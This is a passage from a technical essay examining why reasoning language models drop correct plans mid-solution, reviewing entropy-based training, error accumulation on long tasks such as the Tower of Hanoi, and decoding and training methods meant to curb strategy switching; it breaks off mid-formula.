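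*D-CORE* changes the advantage to steer the model towards high-entropy tokens. So some training recipes do favor uncertainty, but this is an optional addition, usually made to counter methods that steer the model towards low-entropy tokens.

The Qwen3 models in the heatmaps are a complicated case. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training with GRPO on 3,995 problems while controlling entropy so that it rose steadily or stayed stable. Sun and colleagues may therefore be partly right about the training of the largest models. However, BestHub's *How Qwen3 Achieves Multi-Stage Pretraining, Long-Context, and Thought-Controlled RL* explains that the 4B, 8B and 14B models learned by distillation. They trained on larger models' answers and learned to match those models' token probabilities, so they could have inherited a habit of switching without going through the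 same reinforcement learning.

Stable average entropy also doesn't mean that the digits became less certain. Wang and colleagues tracked entropy while training the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO. Training mostly changed the tokens that already had high entropy, while the predictable ones barely changed. At the end, about 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same as at the start. The finished Qwen3-8B model was still almost certain of about half its tokens, so any pressure in training had left many predictable tokens in place.

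In AlgBench, Sun and colleagues tested both Skywork-OR1-32B and the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Skywork's developers worked to prevent early entropy collapse, and *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) calls this prevention essential for good test performance. If keeping entropy up caused many over-shifts, the Skywork model might do worse than the DeepSeek model on globally optimised problems. It scored 29% on them, while the DeepSeek model scored 26%, and it was ahead on six of the seven algorithms in the category. These scores show no sign of the harm that the hypothesis predicts, but the extra training could have improved other skills enough to hide a rise in over-shifts, and there are no published error labels for either model.

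### Training on the most uncertain tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang and colleagues still rewarded whole responses for correct answers, but they updated the model using only the most uncertain fifth of tokens in each batch. The other four-fifths, which would include most digits and brackets, had no direct influence on the updates. This may look like stronger support for the idea that modern training neglects predictable tokens.

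The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Updates from all tokens | Updates from the most uncertain fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

The largest model gained the most, and it also did better on a programming test, although its training problems were mainly mathematical. When Wang and colleagues instead trained the 8B model on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens, it did much worse. They conclude that reinforcement learning works mainly by improving the choices at uncertain positions, which they call forks.

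Training in this experiment concentrated on the positions where a model either continues or writes "wait". It ignored predictable digits, so it didn't directly reward or penalise the model for writing them. Responses became longer, by about 24% for the 32B model. Some of the extra text could be changes of strategy, but Wang and colleagues didn't count them, so we don't know whether this kind of training makes over-shifts more or less common.

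The idea has remained influential. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites it as evidence that updates from high-entropy tokens are more efficient, especially in larger models. Other researchers divide the tokens differently. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main drivers of entropy collapse, which fits Cui and colleagues' account. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* does single out low-entropy tokens, but it limits how much training can change them.

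*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (May 2026) casts some doubt on the importance of choosing uncertain tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-8B base model on only the most uncertain fifth of its tokens, and its average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 34.4%, the same as with all tokens. But a random fifth did nearly as well, at 33.7%. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues, who also found little benefit at this size. The result for small models is therefore weak evidence that uncertain tokens are special, and the comparison with a random fifth still needs to be made for the 32B model.

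Most of the study concerns attention entropy, which is easy to confuse with token entropy. When a model computes its next token, it gives different weights to the earlier tokens. Attention entropy measures how widely those weights are spread:

H = −Σ a log a / log N,

where a is the weight on each earlier token and N is the number of tokens the model can see. Suppose that a model with 100 visible tokens fills in f(6) and divides its attention equally between f(5), f(3) and f(2). The attention entropy is log 3 / log 100, or about 0.24. The token entropy of the answer could still be almost zero, because the model may be certain that the next digit is 2. Across nearly 98,000 tokens, the two measures had a correlation of only −0.19.

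Training on the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable but less effective than full training, averaging 31.7%. With the highest fifth, five of eight runs collapsed. A token with low attention entropy may still be highly unpredictable, and a bracket or digit may have high attention entropy, so these results don't prove that low-entropy tokens keep reasoning stable and don't directly test Sun and colleagues' hypothesis.

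### What could still be true

Only part of the original claim is plausible. Training doesn't generally penalise predictable tokens, and the heatmaps don't show that these tokens are unusually common before a switch. But a model could become more likely to leave a correct plan after a long run of predictable steps, particularly if its training kept entropy high at the points between steps.

To be interesting, this has to mean more than that long tables offer more chances to switch. Suppose there is a 1% chance of switching at the end of each line, however predictable the line was. Over 64 lines, the chance of at least one switch is

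1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%.

A model could therefore abandon nearly half of its long tables even if it had no tendency to avoid digits and brackets. The low-entropy hypothesis is correct only if predictable preceding text raises the chance that the model abandons the table at each line.

### How to test it

A good test would start with problems for which a program can compute the whole table, so that there is no doubt about the plan or the entries. Researchers could take a correct, half-finished table and write it out in three ways:

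- a short version, with one brief line per entry
- a long predictable version, which repeats the same brackets and labels on every line
- an equally long but less predictable version, with the wording varied from line to line.

All three versions would contain the same recurrence and the same correct entries. The researchers would measure the entropy of each version to check that the wording had the intended effect, then let the model continue from the end of a line. People or a carefully checked LLM judge would classify each continuation as continuing the table, checking an entry and then returning to it, or dropping the plan.

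If predictability matters, the model should drop the plan more often after the predictable long version than after the varied one. If only length matters, the two long versions should give similar results, and both should differ from the short one. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in how often the model drops the plan, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 700 continuations per version. These should come from many different problems, since repeated continuations of one table may all reflect a peculiarity of that table. Odd wording might also make the model drop the plan, so it would help to write each version in several styles.

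That would test the effect of the tokens but not the role of training. To test training, researchers could train copies of the same base model on the same problems with no entropy bonus, a bonus on every token, or a bonus on every token except the digits and brackets needed for the table. If Sun and colleagues are right, the model with the bonus on every token should over-shift most, and exempting the necessary tokens should clearly reduce over-shifts. If exempting them makes no difference but both bonuses increase over-shifts, the cause is more likely extra uncertainty between steps. If all three models drop correct plans equally often, an entropy bonus isn't the cause.

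## What else could make a model drop a correct plan?

Over-shifts have at least three possible causes besides predictable tokens. The plan may be too long to write out, the model may make a mistake and treat it as a flaw in the plan, or training may have taught the model to switch plans too readily. Different traces could have different causes. The table shows when each cause should make a model switch plans and what should prevent the switch.

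| Possible cause | When the model should switch | What should make switches rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Early, once it has worked out how long the plan is | Smaller problems or a higher output limit |
| Execution errors | After a wrong entry, especially one that leads to a contradiction | Correcting the wrong entry |
| Training | At any point, even in a short table without mistakes | Training on plans that the model carries through to the end |

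Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on over-shifts themselves. Most of the evidence comes from studies of accuracy on long tasks, which show that models fail but rarely show whether they changed strategy first.

### When the table is too big

In a larger, invented version of the contestant problem, the model has to choose 4 of 20 people, each with two scores from 0 to 20, so that the two totals are as close as possible. If several selections are equally close, it should choose the one with the highest combined score.

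The plan in the AlgBench trace uses a table with four indices. Here they would be the number of people considered so far (0 to 20), the number selected (0 to 4) and the two totals (0 to 80 each), which gives

21 × 5 × 81 × 81 = 688,905 cells.

A smaller table would also work. How close the two totals are depends only on their difference, so one index from −80 to 80 can replace them, and each cell can hold the highest combined score for that difference. The model could also list every possible selection instead of using a table.

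| Method | Entries | Tokens at 10 per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Table with both totals | 688,905 | 6,889,050 |
| Table with the difference | 16,905 | 169,050 |
| List of all selections | 4,845 | 48,450 |

None of these fits into the 32,000 tokens or so that Sun and colleagues allowed for a response.

The full tables are larger than necessary, because no selection can reach most of their cells. With one person selected, for example, neither total can be above 20. If the model writes only the reachable cells, the table with both totals needs at most 27,895 entries, and the table with the difference needs at most 4,725. At ten tokens per entry, the smaller table would still be too long, at about 47,000 tokens, but it would fit if the model used six tokens per entry.

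So a model that sets up the first table and then writes "wait, maybe there is a better solution" could well be right. The first plan is correct, but the model can't finish it within the limit. The second is much shorter and still uses dynamic programming, so switching to it would be sensible rather than an over-shift. Dropping both tables for a greedy guess is harder to defend, although the model may not know an exact method that fits within the limit.

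In the printed AlgBench trace, the model stopped after a few starting values, before it had filled in any of the table. That timing fits the explanation that models drop plans that take too much computation. But the model didn't mention the table's size, and its faulty formula would have been another reason to stop.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A well-known argument in 2025 was about whether models fail on long tasks because of the length or because of their own mistakes. It began in June, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8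 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

The reasoning models solved small puzzles but almost never solved large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, they began to fail at seven or eight disks. When the prompt included the algorithm, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same size. The same happened on a second, less familiar puzzle, so the main problem was not that the models didn't know the method.

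The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although most had used only part of their allowance of up to 64,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a similar drop and suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by Claude Opus, argues that the models understood the puzzle and chose not to write out the whole solution. In one replication, a model gave part of the solution and wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". The reply also points out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

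DeepSeek-R1 reacted similarly to length when Goedecke gave it a ten-disk puzzle with one of Apple's prompts. The model calculated that it needed 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a more systematic method. But Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so the list would take only about 10,000 tokens. The method the model turned to would have produced the same moves, so it would not have saved any writing. If models overestimate the work involved this badly, they may abandon tables they have room to finish, and those cases would be over-shifts.

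The output limit explains little of the collapse. By Lawsen's figures, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and those with more than 12 disks. They also showed that the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks. If the models were only saving space, they would stop after a run of correct moves instead of making a wrong one. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens and also concluded that the budget wasn't the main obstacle.

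Length may still have had an indirect effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. Perhaps the model took more shortcuts when it predicted that the solution would be longer. This is only a guess, because neither side counted how often models replaced the algorithm.

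### Do models give up on long tasks?

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared people and models on the same puzzles. People's successful attempts were longer than their failed ones, but models wrote more when they failed, even after the researchers controlled for the puzzle. The models' failed traces contained more hedging or more repetition, depending on the test. If models dropped correct plans only because of the work involved, you would expect them to stop early when they struggled. The results count against simple giving up, but not against the search for a method that takes less work, which would also make a trace longer.

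Some models run out of tokens even when the plan is short. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), eight reasoning models used all of their 32,768 tokens on counting tasks with 40 to 100 items. Going through the items one by one would have taken about a tenth of that. The paper attributes this to the models getting stuck in a loop of checking. Running out of tokens is therefore not good evidence that a plan was too long to carry out.

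### How small errors add up

A model that never leaves its plan can still fail most of the time on a long table. If it gets each step right with probability p, and it never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

For the 4,725 entries of the smaller selection table it is below 1%, although some wrong entries wouldn't affect the answer.

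Turned around, the formula gives the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,930 at 99.99%. Small improvements in accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

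They also designed a task that leaves almost nothing to plan. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to many common words. It then gets a list of words, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the list of words is the plan, so a wrong total nearly always means the model executed the plan badly.

When models had to answer without reasoning, they soon made errors. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but after 15 turns with one word each, it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Its accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and this happened with larger models too.

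Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' traces didn't refer back to those answers. But the errors were in earlier turns of a conversation, so the result may not hold for a model filling in a table, which has to use its own earlier entries within the same trace.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words reasoning models could add up in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per step that this implies, assuming a constant error rate and no corrections.

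| Model | Steps | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones are much better at long tasks, but length still matters. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code to build working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on tasks with 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. The score fell much less when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. Building a world is very different from filling in a table, so this is only weak evidence of how current models would do on AlgBench.

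*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a follow-up to the word-adding study, scores the parts of each step separately in Qwen3 models of the same sizes. The models kept count reliably as long as nobody inserted extra text. The paper draws no conclusion from this, because a model can keep a count going just by continuing the pattern. But the result fits poorly with the idea that predictable runs make models abandon their plans, since the predictable part of each step was the one that stayed reliable.

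### Does a sudden collapse mean a change of strategy?

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) show in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that accumulated small errors can make accuracy drop sharply at a certain length, so a sharp drop doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the algorithm.

They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight repetitive tasks. In the dynamic programming task, the model gets a list of numbers and has to pick the ones with the largest sum without taking two neighbours. The prompt includes detailed pseudocode, so the model doesn't have to find the method.

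The simple formula pⁿ didn't fit the results well, probably because errors at different steps are related. Raju and Netrapalli instead assume that small errors in the model's attention build up with the length of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token once they pass a threshold. For a task of length c, this gives an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where r measures the noise and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

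The table compares this with a constant error rate. The noise value (r = 0.0001) is invented, and the constant rate is set so that both formulas agree at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |
| 400 | 16% | 6% |

When errors accumulate, a model's accuracy is almost perfect on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer, even though the model uses the same method throughout. The accuracy of all three models followed the formula on the dynamic programming task and on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied. This doesn't rule out over-shifts, because the study measured only final accuracy, but it means a collapse in accuracy isn't evidence for them.

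The formula failed completely in only one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy went up and down with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different algorithms for different lengths. When their prompt required a digit-by-digit algorithm, the results fitted the formula again. If they are right, the length of a problem can affect which algorithm a model uses, although this would be a choice at the start and not an over-shift.

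### Some steps are much harder than others

Errors may also cluster at a few steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied this with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap places. With n checkers of each colour, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

They called the model separately for each move, giving it only the full strategy and the current board. The model returned the next move and the resulting board. It had no half-finished trace to reconsider, so an over-shift in the usual sense couldn't happen. In a second version, the model answered each step repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, solved the whole puzzle.

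| Checkers per colour | Moves | One answer per move | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% |

Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because the model solved nearly all the puzzles of one size and none of the next smaller size. The failures came from a few boards on which it was wrong more than half the time, so voting didn't correct the mistake. GPT-5.2 typically added an extra blue checker to a long row of them, while o4-mini tended to leave out a red one. The models mostly had trouble with different boards.

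On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was low at every step (at most 8% with up to 12 disks). *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the collapse on that puzzle to the solution's length, which doubles with each added disk, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

A dynamic programming table could have hard steps too, such as an entry that depends on many others or a row with long runs of the same digit. Researchers could check whether models abandon their plans just after these steps.

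### From a mistake to an over-shift

An execution error could lead to an over-shift, though it isn't one itself. Suppose a model filling in the coin table writes f(3) = 2 by mistake, and a few lines later finds that a single 3 coin makes 3. It could correct the entry, or it could reject the recurrence and switch to taking the largest coin first. In the second case, a slip would have led the model to abandon a correct plan, though its reason would look sensible in the trace.

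This would fit d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's interpretation of their own results, that a change of strategy often signals that an attempt is already going wrong. AlgBench's label totals couldn't show such a link, because they count the wrong entry and the switch as separate errors.

A simple experiment would be to collect traces in which the model drops its plan after a wrong entry, correct that entry, and let the model continue from there. If it keeps to the table much more often than when it continues from the uncorrected text, the mistake probably contributed to the switch.

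### What training could teach

Sun and colleagues blame training for models' failure to understand algorithms, but training could also affect how models execute an algorithm they do understand. Published solutions to dynamic programming problems are often programs, which leave the calculation to a computer. A model may therefore see many recurrences in training but few large tables filled in entry by entry.

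In tests by Shojaee and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in the river-crossing puzzle, even on versions with short solutions. They suggest a similar explanation, that larger river-crossing puzzles may be rare on the web and the model may therefore have seen few examples. This is plausible, but they had no access to the training data.

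Training could also reward a model for changing strategy if doing so improves its accuracy on average. In the invented example below, a model's first plan is correct in 30% of its training attempts. The table shows how often the model gets the right answer when it keeps that plan and when it switches.

| | Plan correct | Plan wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 90% | 5% | 30.5% |
| Switch | 60% | 40% | 46% |

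When first plans are often wrong, a model that can't tell whether its plan is correct does better by switching, so reinforcement learning would strengthen the habit of switching. That habit hurts on problems where the first plan is usually right. If 80% of plans are correct, staying succeeds 73% of the time and switching only 56%. With these success rates, staying is better once more than about 54% of plans are correct.

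AlgBench may be closer to the second situation, because its prompts name the algorithm. But nobody has measured these rates for a real model, so the example shows only that ordinary rewards could produce over-shifts even without a penalty on predictable tokens. Developers could test this explanation by training copies of a model on problem sets that differ in how often the obvious first plan works.

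### Do models mix up the strategies they have learned?

Models may also learn several ways to solve the same problem and slip from one into another. Li, Song and colleagues tested this directly in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (November 2026) by training small Qwen3 models on two search methods at once. They are not the team that wrote *ARBOR*.

In each problem, the model starts with a stock of resources and must reach a goal by applying rules, such as turning one A and one B into a D. Breadth-first search examines all the positions close to the start before moving further away. Depth-first search follows one line as far as it goes before backing up. The training data contained a complete solution by each method for every problem, with no indication of which method a solution used.

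The models learned both methods. A 4B model solved 99.2% of 1,000 test problems. When it attempted each of 200 problems eight times, it solved 189 of them by both methods.

The team then replayed 24,000 responses from models of four sizes, from 0.6B to 14B, at six stages of training. A program checked each step and found the first error in each of the 5,318 responses that had one.

| What the model had to do | First errors | Error rate per step |
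|---|---|---|
| Record a position as new | 2,761 | 0.30% |
| Recognise a position it had already reached | 2,143 | 0.26% |
| Write out the final plan | 218 | 1.15% |
| Choose which position to examine next | 63 | 0.01% |

In the first two rows, which account for 92% of first errors, the model lost track of the state of the search. In most of these cases it applied the right rule and got the right result, but confused a new position with an old one. In the coin problem, this would be like forgetting which entries are already in the table.

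A change of search method would show up as an error in choosing the next position, and those errors were rare. In a separate set of runs with the 4B model, the team looked for switches between the two methods before the first error and found none at any of six stages of training. Elsewhere, using a looser check that also covered the text after an error, they found switches in 43 of 4,000 responses across the four model sizes after the first pass through the training data, but in only one after the fifth.

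The team also tested how much the tracking errors mattered. They took 767 responses, went back to just before the first error and told the model only whether the next position was new. The share of continuations with a fully correct search and a valid final plan rose from 16.5% to 44.5%. But about 87% of continuations ended in a valid plan with or without the hint, because there is often more than one route to the goal. Errors may affect the final answer more in a dynamic programming table, where later entries depend directly on earlier ones.

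### How far does this apply to large models?

The study is good evidence that learning two strategies doesn't by itself make a model switch between them. It is much weaker evidence about over-shifts in large reasoning models, because its models were trained differently. They learned by imitating complete searches that never changed method, with no examples of reconsidering and no reinforcement learning that might have rewarded writing "wait". We would expect models trained this way to keep to their strategy, so the result doesn't rule out that other kinds of training cause over-shifts.

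The search problems also use a rigid notation that lets a program recognise each method from the order of the steps. Li and colleagues point out that solutions in ordinary language can share long openings or change strategy for good reasons. The check could detect a switch only if the response contained at least two choices that distinguished the methods, so it could have missed switches in responses that went wrong early. The comparison of training methods used one model size and one training run for each method.

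The researchers also ran a smaller test on larger models. Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered difficult questions from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-6 Astra found 3,197 errors in their failed attempts. When the researchers asked the models about each of those steps separately, four times each, the models failed at most once in 84% of cases. Most of the errors were therefore slips on steps the models were able to do.

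Correcting one error and letting the model continue raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models often failed again later. These gains are uncertain because an independent check of Qwen's GPQA errors confirmed only 6 of 11 corrections. The test suggests that local mistakes also matter in larger models. But the researchers didn't record whether a model had changed strategy, so some errors could have come after an over-shift or caused one.

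## Can decoding or training make a model keep to its plan?

Several methods make reasoning models switch approaches less often, and some also raise accuracy on mathematics and coding. Their developers wanted to reduce underthinking or shorten responses, and nobody seems to have tested any of them on a model filling in a dynamic programming table. The simplest methods change only decoding, which is how the model picks each next token, so they need no further training.

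### Penalising the words that start a switch

A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term underthinking, proposed a thought-switching penalty (TIP) that lowers the scores of words such as "alternatively" near the start of each thought:

new score = old score − α, for a switching word among the first β tokens of a thought.

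All other scores stay the same. The team chose α = 3 and β = 600 after trying a range of values on problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME.

Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by e³, or about 20. If a model would have started its next sentence with "alternatively" 25% of the time, the penalty cuts that to 1.6%. But a word that the model strongly prefers can still appear. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 492 uses of "wait" in the responses that used it most and found that the model had given it an average probability of 88%. The penalty would cut a probability of 88% to 27%.

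The table shows TIP's results. Accuracy is averaged over 32 attempts per problem, so the scores differ a little from the team's earlier ones for the same models.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Hardest level of MATH-500 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
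| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

The largest gain in accuracy came with the smallest cut in switching words. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words but gained only one point in accuracy, which could be chance. If switching had been causing many of the wrong answers, you would expect larger cuts in switching words to come with larger gains in accuracy.

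Wang and colleagues also report that TIP lowered QwQ's underthinking score on AIME 2024 from 40.6% to 35.8%. But this version of the score counts every right answer as zero, so it falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives the average among wrong responses alone, which barely changed:

40.6 / 0.617 ≈ 65.8% without TIP, and 35.8 / 0.559 ≈ 64.0% with it.

When QwQ still got a problem wrong, it was wasting almost as much of its response as before.

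TIP may also work poorly for long tables because its penalty ends after 600 tokens. At ten tokens per entry, a model that writes its table as a single thought reaches that limit after 60 entries, and TIP then no longer discourages it from switching.

Asking a model to persist didn't work. Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 72.4%, compared with 73.8% without the prompt, and it used nearly as many switching words. The prompt also asked for brief answers, which may have weakened the instruction to persist. *SmartSwitch* reports that a simpler prompt raised a small model's score only from 28.9% to 29.0%. In AlgBench, models still abandon the algorithm when the prompt names the one to use.

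### Banning the words

NOWAIT goes further than TIP by making the words almost impossible to write at any point in the reasoning. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 17 words that often mark reflection, including "wait", "but", "maybe", "check" and "now". They gave a large negative score to almost every token that contains one of them.

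The aim was to save tokens without losing accuracy, and this mostly worked for large models. Qwen3-32B used 13–16% fewer tokens on three mathematics tests. Its accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and fell from 66.7% to 64.4% on AIME 2025. The model could still check its work using different words. In one printed example, it noticed and discarded an invalid solution to an equation.

The smaller distilled Qwen3 models (4B, 8B and 14B) did much worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that these models depend on the words to structure their reasoning and can't check their work properly without them. AlgBench's charts of indicator words cover five models, including these three, so a ban could be especially risky for the models with the most published evidence of over-shifts.

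A ban would also block useful checks along with over-shifts. In the coin problem, it would block "wait, maybe take the largest coin first", but also "wait, let me check f(3)", which might catch a wrong entry before other entries depend on it.

### Steering the model's internal state

Models can switch approaches without using any of the words that a decoding penalty targets. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAL* that when they penalised some reflection and switching words, thoughts beginning with other such words became more common. Their method therefore changes the numbers inside the model that represent what it has written so far.

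They ran each model on 1,000 mathematics problems, split the responses at blank lines and used keywords to sort the pieces into three groups: execution, reflection (checking earlier work) and transition (changing approach). They then calculated the average internal state at the boundaries for execution, and did the same for reflection and transition combined. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

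S = average for execution − average for reflection and transition.

While the model solves a new problem, SEAL adds a multiple of the vector S to its internal state at the end of each thought, which pushes it towards continuing the work. Of the decoding methods, SEAL encourages execution most directly. But because S combines reflection with transition, it discourages checking as well as switching.

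SEAL raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500 from 67.0% to 78.0%. Much of that gain may depend on greedy decoding, which Chen and colleagues used in their main tests and which can make a model repeat itself endlessly. *SteadyThought* tested the same model with random sampling and reported 82.0% accuracy without SEAL and 82.6% with it.

Another weakness is that most of the boundaries the keywords mark don't reliably reproduce the behaviour they are supposed to represent, according to *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). A vector built from the 36 most reliable boundaries raised accuracy to 49.6%, compared with 42.6% for SEAL's original vector and 18.2% with no steering. Vectors built from equally small random samples did worse, so the gain came from choosing better boundaries.

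### Returning to a promising thought

TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL discourage switching whether or not the current approach is any good. *SmartSwitch*, from October 2025, tries to step in only when the model abandons a good one:

1. It watches for phrases such as "alternatively".
2. When one appears, a process reward model (a second model trained to grade reasoning steps) scores the thought that came before it.
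3. If the score is above 0.7, SmartSwitch deletes the start of the new approach and goes back to the end of the old one.
4. It inserts a sentence that calls the idea promising and tells the model to explore it further.

It does this at most three times per problem. On AIME 2024, the reported accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% for TIP. The scoring seems to be essential, because a version that intervened at every switch, up to the same limit, lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%.

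The reported gains are hard to trust, because they almost disappear when the threshold changes slightly.

| Model (AIME 2024) | No intervention | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 or 0.71 (same score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
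| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

It would be strange for five different models to need exactly the same threshold, and for three of them to do worse than with no intervention when the threshold moves by 0.01. The team describes its scores as averages over 32 attempts per problem, but every score in the last two columns corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. Averages over that many attempts would rarely do this, so the scores look more like the results of single runs, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. If the team also picked the threshold because it did best on this test, the reported gains would be inflated.

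### Training on the choice between staying and switching

*SteadyThought*, from October 2026, trains the model itself to prefer staying with a promising thought. It builds its training examples from the model's own attempts at olympiad-level mathematics problems.

First, it finds places where the model may have switched. It splits each response at blank lines and flags a boundary if the next piece begins with one of nine phrases, such as "alternatively" or "another approach". It also flags a boundary if token entropy is high at both the end of one piece and the start of the next. For each model, the team checked a sample of 60 responses and chose the lowest entropy threshold at which at least 80% of the flagged boundaries were real switches.

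Other researchers' evidence on using entropy this way is mixed. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens and found that the high-entropy ones were mainly transition words, so a trace's average entropy roughly indicates how many it contains. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that traces with higher average entropy were no more likely to contain a real change of strategy. Together, these results suggest that many transition words don't mark a change of strategy. SteadyThought uses local entropy spikes instead of averages, so it may avoid some of this problem.

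Next, the method tests whether the abandoned thought could have worked. It gives the model the problem and that one thought, then bans words such as "wait", "but" and "however" so the model has to continue that line of reasoning. If the forced continuation reaches the right answer, the method keeps it. For Qwen3-8B, 1,051 responses contained 15,185 thoughts, which produced 1,757 usable examples.

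In the coin problem, the thought might be the recurrence and the entries up to f(3). A forced continuation would fill in f(4), f(5) and f(6) and give the answer, two coins. That continuation becomes the preferred text, and what the model originally wrote after the switch becomes the rejected text.

Training then makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one. For a problem Q, a thought T, a preferred continuation w and a rejected continuation l, the loss that training tries to reduce is

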